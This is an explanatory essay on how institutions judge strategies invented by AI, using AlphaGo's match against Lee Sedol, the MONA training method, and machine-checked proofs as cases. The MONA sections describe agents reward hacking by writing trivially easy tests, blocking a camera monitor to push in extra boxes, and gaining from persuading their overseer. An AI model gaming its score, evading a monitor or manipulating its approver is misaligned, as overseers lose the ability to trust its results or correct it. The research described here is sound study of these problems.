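# How institutions vet and adopt strategies invented by AI systems

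## Why a strategy invented by a machine is hard to judge

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes produce strategies that nobody taught them. A strategy is a plan of several steps whose value depends on how the steps work together, such as a line of play in a board game, a way of running a data centre or a plan for moving an army. When a plan could have serious consequences, an overseer usually has to approve it. The overseer may be one person, a panel or a whole institution, and vetting means the checks the overseer makes before the plan is used. An overseer who could have devised the plan can vet it by retracing the reasoning behind it. This may be impossible when a machine invented the plan, because the training that produced it can leave no reasoning to retrace.

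The best-known example comes from Go, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. The second and fourth games show most of what makes a machine's strategy hard to judge.

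### Move 37 and move 78

In game 2 AlphaGo played black, and its stone at move 37 was a shoulder hit, which is placed diagonally against an opposing stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Shoulder hits are common, but AlphaGo played this one on the fifth line from the edge. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) repeats a saying Go players learn, that the fourth line gives influence over the surrounding board, the third gives territory, and the second gives only defeat. A shoulder hit on the fifth line lets the opponent collect territory along the fourth, one row more than players were normally willing to give away. Such a placement so early in a game went strongly against tradition, according to Envisioning's *Move 37*, and professional commentators at first took it for a mistake.

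Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, based on AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the program that suggests moves. DeepMind had trained the network on 30 million moves from expert human games until it could predict the human's choice 57 per cent of the time, according to Google's *AlphaGo*. The 1 in 10,000 figure therefore measures how unusual the move was, not whether it was good.

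Lee left the room, came back, thought for an unusually long time, and resigned after 211 moves. DeepMind's head, Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls the move decisive and says that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. That is the company's account, and those of professional players were less tidy. An Younggil, quoted in Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, called Lee's reply "exquisite" and thought the lead changed hands several times afterwards. Yoo Changhyuk blamed the loss on Lee's errors in overtime, in a remark Hassabis (2016) recorded that day in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*. Winning the game does not prove that each of AlphaGo's moves was sound. Better evidence for this move came in 2019, when AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* analysed the position with KataGo, a later and very strong Go program. KataGo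 would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move.

The commentators were misled partly because they judged one move in isolation. Kierulf (2016), writing in *AlphaGo Don't Care* on the day of the game, pointed to two earlier moves in the same area. Move 15 was a small threat that professionals usually save until much later. AlphaGo added move 29, and the shoulder hit at move 37 then made the whole group of stones work together, with ten points of territory as a by-product. On their own, move 15 looked premature and move 37 looked too high. Their merit lay in how the three moves combined, which nobody could see until all three had been played.

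Three days later, in game 4, AlphaGo again played moves that looked absurd, but these were real mistakes. Lee had taken territory around the edges and let AlphaGo build a large area in the centre. At move 78 he wedged a stone into the middle of that area, and AlphaGo answered badly. According to posts by Hassabis quoted in NPR's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), AlphaGo's value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a given position, still gave about 70 per cent at move 79, and the estimate collapsed only at move 87. From move 87 to move 101 the program played one very bad move after another, and it resigned at move 180.

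These moves in game 4 were errors, but the commentators were slow to say so because they had learned from game 2 to defer to AlphaGo. ZME Science (2016) reported that they would have called the moves errors at once if any other player had made them, but AlphaGo had played bizarre moves before and won.

Neither a move's rarity nor expert admiration would have shown professionals whether it was sound. Google gave Lee's move 78 the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human as AlphaGo's move 37. The Chinese champion Gu Li called move 78 divine, but *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) recounts that Redmond, the professional who had commentated on the game in English, reviewed the move and was convinced by the next day that it did not work. KataGo's analysis in AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) supports Redmond's view, as KataGo answers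 the move and keeps a comfortable lead. Within the same week, professionals had also mistaken AlphaGo's move 37, which was sound, for a blunder.

AlphaGo's own estimate of who was winning could not reliably show whether it had made a mistake. The estimate was useful in game 2, where it favoured AlphaGo from the midway point while the professionals could not tell who was ahead, as the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) noted. In game 4 it stayed steady after a real error and was wrong for eight moves, just when it mattered. In game 5 AlphaGo let a whole group of its stones die, but this apparent blunder was harmless, and AlphaGo won. Fan Hui, the European champion who wrote DeepMind's official commentary, checked the data and found that the estimate had barely moved. In *Game 5*, he calls the choice foolish by the standard of the best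 local move but says that AlphaGo was by no means behind on the whole board.

### How self-play finds what nobody taught

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to a higher score become more likely. In Go, the score is a win or a loss. After the program finishes a game, the training procedure makes the winning side's moves slightly more likely in similar positions and the losing side's moves slightly less likely. Each game has little effect, but over a very large number of games the program comes to favor the kinds of moves that tend to win.

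In these games AlphaGo played against another version of itself, a method called self-play, so its opponent was always about the right strength. A new trick worked only until the other copy learned to counter it, and then AlphaGo needed a better one. DeepMind started AlphaGo on human games and then had it play itself hundreds of thousands of times, by Hassabis's count. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play without any human games and became stronger still. The procedure doesn't reward moves for looking familiar or penalise them for looking ugly. During a real game, the program also searches ahead along promising lines and rates the positions they lead to. This is how it could choose a move that its own network estimated a human would have a one in 10,000 chance of playing.

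Training produces a very large set of numbers, with no account of why they work. One of AlphaGo's creators admitted to having no idea what moves the program would come up with. Its mistakes are also hard to predict. In self-play, a program trains against a copy of itself and corrects only the errors that the copy exploits, so if both have the same blind spot, they may never find it. After game 4, lead researcher David Silver said in remarks published by beSUCCESS that it was hard to know when and where such holes would occur, and that internal evaluation alone was a poor way to find them. The programmers also admitted that they did not play Go well enough to probe AlphaGo's weaknesses.

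Stronger human judges do better, but only up to a point. In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top player by a wide margin, played a three-game match against the Go program KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. In Lantz's *Go Lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse argues that Shin was better than KataGo at reading, or working out what follows from a sequence of moves, but worse at deciding which of the resulting positions was better. Outside Go, too, an overseer may follow every step of a plan and still be unable to tell whether its outcome is worth pursuing.

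Shin also lost the first game partly because he misread KataGo's odd third move. He concluded that the program was setting traps for a weaker opponent instead of playing its best. He became too cautious, then overcompensated by attacking in the centre. Morse had drawn a similar inference from the same move, although the organisers had turned down the program's special settings for handicap games. Shin won the next two games. He had evidently learned a great deal from ten years of studying with such programs, but he could still misread a strange move.

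### When the score is only an approximation

Surprising strategies are fairly safe to try in Go because the rules determine who has won, and winning was exactly what DeepMind wanted. If a baffling strategy keeps beating strong opponents, it clearly serves its purpose, and if it fails, the only harm is a lost game.

Commentators misjudged AlphaGo's move 167, late in game 2, because they were counting points, which usually track winning but here did not. The move gave ground and looked like an obvious mistake. But AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning and was indifferent to the margin, so it would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by 20 points. An Younggil suggested that a slack-looking move might be better read as "a declaration of victory".

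Most institutions are in the opposite position, because their AI works from the approximation. A hospital wants patients to recover, but it cannot turn that goal into a rule that reliably identifies the best plan. Suppose it instead scores plans for its emergency department by how long patients wait, on average, between registering and seeing a doctor. A system that searches through enough plans may find one that keeps patients in ambulances outside, which delays their registration. This would improve the score but leave patients worse off. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers would not want if they understood it.

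Because of reward hacking, a strange strategy can be bad even when the program has calculated perfectly, if the score it maximizes is only approximate. In Go, a strange strategy could be bad only because the program had miscalculated, as it did in game 4. A long record of high scores is therefore less reassuring when the score is approximate, since a plan that exploits the scoring also scores well. A more powerful search will find more real discoveries, but also more exploits. The hospital's managers cannot judge the plan by its score alone and have to understand something about how the plan achieves it.

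### Two ways to be wrong

AlphaGo had no overseer during the match. Aja Huang, a DeepMind team member and strong amateur player, placed the stones where the program indicated. If he had held a veto, using it on move 37 would have been a false rejection (turning down a good strategy), and allowing the moves that followed Lee's wedge in game 4 would have been a false acceptance (approving a bad one).

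| | The strategy is good | The strategy is bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer approves** | Correct acceptance (allowing move 37) | False acceptance (allowing moves 87 to 101 of game 4) |
| **Overseer rejects** | False rejection (vetoing move 37) | Correct rejection (vetoing moves 87 to 101 of game 4) |

An overseer can avoid rejecting good proposals by approving everything, or avoid approving bad ones by approving nothing, but avoiding both errors at once is hard. Suppose reviewers score every proposal on how sound it looks. Good proposals tend to score higher than bad ones, but the scores overlap. Assume each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, with the averages one standard deviation apart. If the pass mark is halfway between the averages, reviewers approve 31 per cent of the bad proposals and reject 31 per cent of the good ones. If they raise the pass mark by one standard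 deviation, they approve only 7 per cent of the bad proposals but reject 69 per cent of the good ones. Moving the pass mark reduces one error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the scores have to separate good proposals from bad ones more clearly. With the averages two standard deviations apart, a pass mark halfway between them reduces both error rates to 16 per cent.

Strategies invented by machines are hard to judge because a reviewer's sense of what looks sound comes from human practice. A good strategy from outside that practice can look as odd as a bad one, so the two get similar scores. Stricter review in general would have blocked AlphaGo's strong move 37 along with its blunders in game 4. Telling good strategies from bad ones more reliably takes better information, such as a test, a proof, an explanation that someone can check, or a reviewer who sees what the others miss.

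How strict a review should be depends on the harm from wrongly approving a strategy and the harm from wrongly rejecting one. Overseers see the first much more easily, because a wrongly approved strategy often fails in public. When they reject a good strategy, usually nobody learns what it would have done. By contrast, people know that AlphaGo's move 37 was good because no one was in a position to stop the program from playing it.

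### What an institution adds

The problems described so far could affect one person judging alone. But before anyone sees a proposal, an institution can set rules for what evidence the proposal will need. The commentators in Seoul had no such rule, and their standard for calling a move a mistake changed with the most recent result. An institution can also act earlier, by limiting which strategies an AI learns in training.

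An institution can also divide the work of judging a strategy between people who understand the system and people who understand the field. On the evening after game 4 of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, and again at breakfast, members of the DeepMind team reviewed the critical positions with the Go professional Michael Redmond. Explaining AlphaGo's collapse took more than either the team's ability to interpret the program's estimates or Redmond's ability to judge the positions. An institution can make such meetings routine, but it then has to decide whose view prevails when the specialists disagree.

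The members of an institution have interests of their own. An official who approves a plan that fails can expect blame, while one who rejects a plan that would have worked will probably never hear of it again. This gives officials a reason to reject good strategies. A developer with a product to sell, or a commander who fears that a rival will move first, has the opposite incentive. These pressures make the standard for approval stricter or looser without helping the institution tell good proposals from bad ones.

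An institution's memory is its most useful advantage and the easiest to misuse. Full records of AlphaGo's games survive, so analysts could return years later with a stronger program and correct the verdicts on moves 37 and 78. But the commentators' memory of game 2 also held them back in game 4. By 2017 professionals were copying some of AlphaGo's tactics in tournaments although, according to Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017), no one fully understood how they led to victory. A record of past decisions helps most when it includes the reasons and evidence as well as the outcome.

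Few studies have followed an institution as it decided whether to adopt an AI-invented strategy. The available evidence comes from games, the history of how armed forces and other bodies adopted new methods, experiments on reviewers, and a few recent trials. Go offers the clearest evidence but is in some ways the least typical case. Its commentators had minutes to form a view, had no decision to make, and learned who had won within hours.

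## Deciding in training which strategies the AI may learn

An institution that trains its own AI makes its first decision about strategies before the system has produced any. It can let the system learn whatever scores well and vet the results afterwards, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo, or it can change the training so that the system learns only plans whose value an overseer can foresee. An institution that buys a finished system inherits the developer's choice.

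Vetting strategies afterwards keeps every good one that the search can find. When a bad one turns up, developers usually patch the score so that it no longer rewards the behaviour. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, point out that patching works only if someone notices that the strategy is bad, finds a fix that doesn't ruin the system, and replaces the running version before it does serious damage. Developers may never notice that a strategy is bad if nobody understands it.

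Using the results of vetting in training can also make vetting less effective. If the AI loses reward every time a monitor flags its behaviour, ordinary reinforcement learning favours anything that avoids the flag, including doing the same thing less visibly. Farquhar and colleagues compare a weak monitor used this way to a weak antibiotic, which leaves behind the bacteria that resist it.

Much research on oversight tries to expand the range of strategies that human experts can understand. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is an alternative developed at Google DeepMind. It leaves that range as it is and tries to give the AI no reason to use strategies outside it. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which the high score depends on at least two steps and no single step is enough.

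### How the objective changes

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes the AI at each step $i$ towards the action that maximises

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, $a_i$ is the action the AI takes there, $r$ is the reward and $T$ is the last step. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the ways the rest of the task might go, given how the AI behaves later. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward shrinks for each step of delay. The sum gives the AI its foresight, because an action that earns nothing now becomes more likely if it leads to a large reward later, whether or not anybody understands the connection.

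MONA removes the sum and puts an overseer's judgement in its place:

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

The first term, $r^{I}$, is the immediate reward. The second, $r^{A}$, is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The training is myopic, or short-sighted, because it never carries a later reward back to an earlier action. The AI can still learn long plans because the overseer looks ahead when giving approval, but only if the overseer can see how each step helps.

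Suppose the AI that plans the hospital's emergency department makes two decisions. It first chooses whether the clock on a patient's wait starts at arrival or at registration. Then it chooses how to shorten waits, either by adding a nurse to assess new arrivals or by holding patients in ambulances until a doctor is free. Managers rate the first decision by how useful they expect it to be. They slightly prefer the clock to start at arrival, because that covers the whole visit, and none of them has thought of holding patients in ambulances. The second decision earns points for short recorded waits. The numbers are invented, and $\gamma$ is 1.

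| Clock starts at | Managers' rating | How the AI shortens waits | Points for short waits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 3 | Extra nurse | 6 | 9 |
| Arrival | 3 | Patients held in ambulances | 0 | 3 |
| Registration | 2 | Extra nurse | 6 | 8 |
| Registration | 2 | Patients held in ambulances | 10 | 12 |

Ordinary training leads the AI to the reward hack in the last row because it has the highest total, 12. Under MONA, the reward for the first decision is only the managers' rating, which is 3 for starting the clock at arrival and 2 for starting it at registration. The AI learns to start the clock at arrival, since the 10 points available later don't count in favour of registration. After that, holding patients in ambulances earns nothing and adding the extra nurse earns 6, so the AI learns to add the nurse. This plan is better despite its lower total of 9, and the AI learns it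 without any manager having to detect the trick.

A lot depends on that first rating, though. If the managers had preferred registration times and given them a 4, perhaps because the hospital's computers already record them, the AI trained with MONA would have started the clock at registration. It would then have learned to hold patients in ambulances to earn the 10 points, unless the managers marked that decision down.

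### The experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea on a programming task. The AI was given a short problem in plain English. It first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the expected output, and then wrote code to solve the problem. A second language model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not how well the tests covered the problem. The AI's reward was the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. The AI could therefore cheat by writing tests that were correct but far too easy.

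The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model that was already good at such problems. To leave room for improvement, they told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They believe this instruction affected its learning in subtle ways. They trained it on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. Both methods used the same ratings and differed only in whether the reward for the code could flow back to the choice of tests.

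At first the model made obvious mistakes, such as returning the larger of two numbers when the problem asked for the smaller. After 300 to 400 training steps, the ordinarily trained model and the MONA model both made fewer of these mistakes, but their tests had begun to differ. One problem asked for code to capitalise the first and last letter of every word in a text. The ordinarily trained model tested only single words and an empty text, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences and single letters.

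By about 500 steps, the ordinary model was clearly hacking. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its code returned the input unchanged, while the MONA model's code sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary model went further, repeating one test ten times and writing code that always gave the same answer.

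Ordinary training did better than MONA on the measured reward but much worse on thorough tests that the researchers had kept out of training. An institution that looked only at the measured reward would have chosen the wrong model. Rating each step separately did not prevent this gap, because ordinary training still favored tests that satisfied the rater and also made the code easy to write.

To study longer plans, the researchers used a toy four-by-four grid world with two boxes and a hole. The task was to push one box into the hole. A camera monitored the hole and ended the run when it detected a box going in. The agent earned 1 point for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 for each move, so it could score higher by using one box to block the camera and then pushing both boxes in. The true score, which the agent never received, counted the second box as a loss.

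The researchers varied how many steps ahead the training looked. With one step, as in MONA, the agent did the task as intended, but with more steps it learned to block the camera. They also trained a neural network in the same world. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from their released data that the ordinary agent ended up hacking 91.5 per cent of the time, while the MONA agent never hacked and did the intended task 99.9 per cent of the time. An agent that started out always using the camera trick also unlearned it under MONA, so the method can remove a trick as well as steer an agent away from discovering one.

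The overseer in this world was ideal, however, because the researchers calculated its approval from a policy that already did the task perfectly and in the intended way. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to succeed reliably, which moved it towards the range where hacking appears. Even with large errors, they found a setting that gave good performance without hacking. A real institution would struggle to find that setting, because recognising it requires knowing the true score.

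A third experiment, on invented loan applications, showed the same difference. Ordinary training produced a model whose decisions depended on the applicant's nationality, despite a monitor meant to prevent this, and MONA did not. The researchers also built an auction game in which they expected ordinary training to teach the bidders to collude. The bidders never settled into collusion, so the game could not show whether MONA prevents it. The other experiments are good evidence that the mechanism does what the formulas imply, but weaker evidence about how it would perform in practice, because the researchers designed the settings to make hacking easy to see and the language models had only two steps to plan.

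### The overseer as part of the training method

Approval can be based on any evidence of how good an action looks in advance. Farquhar and colleagues list human scores, hand-written rules and AI raters that apply stated principles. For more important decisions, they suggest tournaments, whole research projects and prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen and the prices serve as forecasts. In a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add large forecasting exercises and thousands of hours of research into an action's consequences. Because this work happens during training, it can take far longer than the AI would have when in use.

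Approval must not depend on what happened after the AI acted. Suppose the hospital's managers wait to see how the department performs before they rate the choice of clock. The AI starts the clock at registration and holds patients in ambulances, so the recorded waits fall. Impressed, the managers rate the choice 10 when they would otherwise have rated it 2. The AI then learns the trick, because the later result now affects the reward for the first step. Farquhar and colleagues found something similar in one experiment, where the multi-step hack returned when they replaced the forecast with the score that a fixed model achieved by finishing the task.

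There are several options between basing approval on a pure forecast and basing it on observed results, and the protection weakens as approval depends more on results. The most cautious overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the job personally. This rules out many plans that people can recognise as good but could not carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better to judge how useful the action is assuming the AI will continue the job, and they used this kind of approval in their main language-model experiments.

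Using a better forecaster lets the AI learn more strategies, but the forecaster may be predicting the wrong outcome. If a market paid traders for predicting the hospital's recorded waits, a trader who spotted the ambulance trick would bet on registration and have no reason to explain why. Simulating the consequences is even riskier, and a perfect simulation of the AI's whole plan gives much the same incentives as ordinary training.

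The ban on outcomes can be relaxed for small steps. In the discussion under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, recommended letting the overseer of an agent operating a computer see the immediate result of each action. This would prevent many silly errors, and Shah thought it was safe.

The institution's own competence therefore affects which strategies the AI learns. Weak reviewers let bad strategies through after ordinary training, and under MONA they also fail to teach the AI good ones. The paper gives two mathematical results about this. If the approval for each action equals the reward an expert could expect to collect by taking over from that point, a perfectly trained MONA agent scores at least as well as the expert, because at each step it can choose the action with the highest expected reward, even one the expert would not have taken.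 If the approval instead reflects the best possible play from that point on, the agent's play is also the best possible. Both results concern the reward as the designers specified it, so neither shows that the reward captured what they wanted.

Shah expects good overseers to recover much of the performance MONA gives up. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a sufficiently smart overseer could in theory match ordinary training without the hacks, though probably not in practice. The simplest improvement is to have the AI explain why its plan is good, so that the overseer only has to check the explanation. With MONA, the institution has to decide before training starts who rates the steps, how long the raters get and what help they have, rather than leaving these decisions to the review stage, where they would usually belong.

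### The price in lost discoveries

Under MONA, overseers don't approve a strategy whose merit they can't foresee, so the AI has no incentive to learn it, whether it is a trick or a breakthrough. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve this way. Shah told 80,000 Hours that brilliant insights and clever hacks "look basically the same to you as the observer", so an institution that wants to stop the hacks has to give up some of the insights.

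MONA reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. A panel that rejects a proposal leaves a record, so others can reconsider it later, but nobody can reconsider a strategy that training never produced.

The AI can still learn some new strategies. It may work at a speed or scale that people cannot match, which makes new strategies possible. It may also invent a plan and explain convincingly why it would work. It is limited to strategies that overseers can recognise as good, but these include more than the overseers could have thought of themselves.

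Whether it is worth restricting which strategies an AI can learn depends on how much harm a bad novel strategy could do, how much a good one is worth, and how likely training is to find either. In Go, where a bad strategy loses only a game, the restriction would make no sense. Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA most valuable where measures of success are imperfect and overseers do not trust themselves to judge the steps along the way. They advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, whose risks they thought limited, and recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures would be intolerable and no monitor could catch them all.

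Later evidence suggests that measured scores are less trustworthy than that advice assumed. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, the largest of which was to build an entire operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, while hidden tests combined the features as a real user would. Every leading agent scored almost perfectly on the visible tests but lower on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Zhao and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of reward hacking, although some of it may come from agents trying and failing to make the features work together. The agents did not write the visible tests, so the result is a reason for caution about visible scores but little evidence about whether MONA would have helped.

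The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes part of the problem to rewarding only the final result, which leaves an agent free to take any shortcut to reach it. Approving each step is meant to prevent this. In the interview, Shah thought it plausible that developers should already use MONA if multi-step hacking became a serious problem for them. Shah also guessed that MONA might make current models more capable, because ordinary training has to work out from one final reward which of many actions deserved credit, whereas an overseer can, for example, praise the tests and criticise the code. That would take far more human input, and the original experiments did not test the guess.

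### What remains for the vetting stage

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The penalty for long code happened to remove the incentive to do this. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are usually easier to spot and less dangerous than multi-step ones, if designers keep each step small enough to evaluate. It remains uncertain how small the steps would have to be for a very capable system.

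The AI also keeps an incentive to influence its overseer. According to a formal analysis in the paper, an agent trained with MONA has nothing to gain from controlling later situations and rewards, but it gains from raising the approval it receives now. An explanation that helps the overseer look ahead also gives the AI a chance to persuade the overseer. In its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind accepts that a very powerful agent could still exploit approval, but expects the method to leave much less room for gaming the score.

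A reader of the blog post asked whether the training would produce actions that please the judges but achieve nothing. Shah replied that a fairly weak agent's mistakes would tend to correct themselves. An overseer might wrongly approve a click on a restaurant's menu when the task was to book a table, but would then approve going back and clicking on the booking link. This works because the overseer can easily see that opening the menu hasn't booked a table. With an unfamiliar strategy, the overseer may not recognise the mistake at the next step either.

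Even with a careful overseer, steps that each look best at the time can accidentally add up to a hack. MONA also removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning would have added, so a model may still have long-term aims from other parts of its training.

Heath's follow-up made the overseer in the camera world more realistic by replacing the ideal approval with two simple statistical models. One predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other whether it would lead to the hack. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time, and Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. The trials lasted at most 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original, and Heath ran most of them only once. The second model also had to learn what a hack looks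 like, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer does not need to know this.

The size of a step matters a great deal when an institution approves whole strategies. If an AI submits a complete plan, the plan counts as one step in training, however many actions it describes. MONA then removes the incentive to set up a trick across several submissions, but the AI still has an incentive to make the current plan look good. The main remaining protection is the reviewers' own forecast of what the plan would do, and they need a way to check that forecast.

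## Sorting proposals by how they can be checked

A forecast of what a plan will do usually rests on several claims, and reviewers can check some of them without trusting anyone's judgement. An institution can therefore break a proposal into its claims and ask whether a program can verify each one; if not, whether a competent person can confirm it by hand in a few hours; and if not, whether a short trial can measure it. Claims that can't be checked in any of these ways form a fourth class. Their results come late, or only once, or depend on an opponent who adapts, so the institution has to decide on the proposal before it knows whether these claims are true.

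Suppose an AI proposes a new way of running a hospital's emergency department. Its plan could easily contain claims of every kind.

| Class | Claim in the hospital's plan | What checking costs | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program can verify it | Every shift on the new roster has at least two nurses | Putting the claim in exact terms, then very little | Whether the exact terms match what the managers meant |
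| Quick to verify by hand | Closing one clinic frees enough money for an extra nurse | An hour or so of a competent person's time | Why the answer works, and whether a better one exists |
| A short trial can measure it | The extra nurse shortens the time before patients see a doctor | Weeks of work and some risk to patients | Whether the result holds later, elsewhere or on a larger scale |
| Late, once or against an opponent | Fewer experienced staff will leave over the next five years | Expert time, with no certain answer | Most of the claim, until the decision is hard to reverse |

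It makes sense to sort claims instead of whole plans because a plan is only as well checked as its least-checked claim. If the managers approve this plan because a program has verified the roster, they still won't know whether staff will stay.

### Claims a program can verify

The strictest checks come from mathematics. In a machine-checked proof, the claim and every step of the argument are written in a formal language, and a program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how odd it looks. This removes a source of error for the commentators who misjudged AlphaGo, who had to go by how a move looked.

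OpenAI and Anthropic both used Lean, a language for such proofs, when they refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis concerned a logic problem called 3-SAT, which asks whether *n* yes-or-no choices can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. Trying every combination takes up to $2^n$ attempts. According to the hypothesis, there is a fixed number $c$ above zero such that every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, leaving aside a factor that grows much more slowly, as

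$$2^{O\left(n\,\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The fraction $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ approaches zero as $n$ grows, so the exponent eventually falls below $cn$ however small $c$ is. Many other results about which problems are hard assumed the hypothesis. They have now lost that support, although Fortnow points out that they may still be true.

Writing the formal version used to take the most work. Large Lean projects needed teams of volunteers to fill in details, as Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), but AI can now write the code. Some steps are still awkward to formalize. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes the step of showing that a computer can quickly carry out a few simple operations on strings of bits. A written proof would skip this as obvious, but proving it formally is very complicated. Between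 the first draft of that post and its publication, however, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a result that Fortnow had used as an example of the difficulty.

Claims are also arriving faster. In one night in October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), and only some came with Lean proofs. An institution that receives proposals at that rate would have good reason to require a formal proof wherever one is possible, so that its experts can spend their time on the other proposals.

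A proof can be verified without anyone understanding why it works. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) with no human input, and the paper's page is labeled "Human understanding: some parts". The same can happen with a human proof. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls checking every step of a difficult manuscript as a graduate student in 1985. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing" to offer.

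People then worked on making the refutation easier to follow. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted proofs that were simpler but gave weaker bounds. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary proof of 18 pages. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own but that ChatGPT was "invaluable" for exploring approaches. The refutation was already certain by then, so these papers added understanding. Mathematicians can accept a theorem for a while without that understanding, but people carrying out a plan need to know which parts they can change when conditions change.

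### What a proof checker leaves to people

A checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement is the one they wanted. For example, a program would verify that every shift on a hospital's roster has at least two nurses even if the roster had no shifts. The managers meant that the department would be open around the clock with two nurses always present, but nobody wrote down that the shifts had to cover the whole day.

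Readers discussing Lean under one of Fortnow's posts thought this kind of mistake was more likely than a fault in the checker itself, whose bugs seem to appear only when somebody looks for them. One reader replied that a large group of unsupervised AI agents might look for them. Another warned that people who do not know Lean cannot tell what they have formalised. Zvi gives a similar caution in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, saying that the existence of Lean proofs does not show that the results prove what OpenAI asserts.

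In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider compared the 3-SAT result in OpenAI's Lean proof with the version in OpenAI's paper. The Lean bound is slightly weaker, but he found that the Lean version correctly states the intended result and that its bound is still low enough to refute the hypothesis.

Szeider also calculated the input size at which the algorithm starts to save effort, which the paper does not give. On every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, the algorithm tries all the combinations. No computer could store an input large enough to benefit. A company that schedules deliveries by solving such problems therefore has no reason to change its software, even though the theorem is correct and its formal statement matches the intended claim.

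A proof also depends on its assumptions. In a post on the cr.yp.to blog (2026), the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein discusses a 2012 paper that offered "very strong hardness guarantees" for a problem used in encryption. The guarantees hold only if certain other problems about ideal lattices are hard. Bernstein argues that no expert today would advocate relying on that assumption.

An overseer should write down in ordinary language what a proof needs to show before seeing the AI's formal version. Someone who knows both the subject and the formal language can then compare the two, including the definitions that the statement relies on. They should also look for a useless plan that would satisfy the statement, such as the empty roster, and ask for a list of every assumption. This is usually much less work than reading the proof. Leaving the comparison to another AI takes even less work, but that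 AI may misread the statement in the same way as the first, and the checker cannot catch the mistake.

### Claims that are quick to verify by hand

Some answers are hard to find but easy to confirm. The Jacobian conjecture was a long-standing claim about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space around each point, and where it is not zero, the map is reversible close to that point. According to the conjecture, a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere must be reversible as a whole. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a map, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable, that refutes this in three dimensions:

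$$F(x,y,z)=\begin{pmatrix}(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\ y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\ 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\end{pmatrix}$$

A short calculation shows that the determinant is always −2. Yet the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. For example, the third coordinate of the map's output at the second point is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

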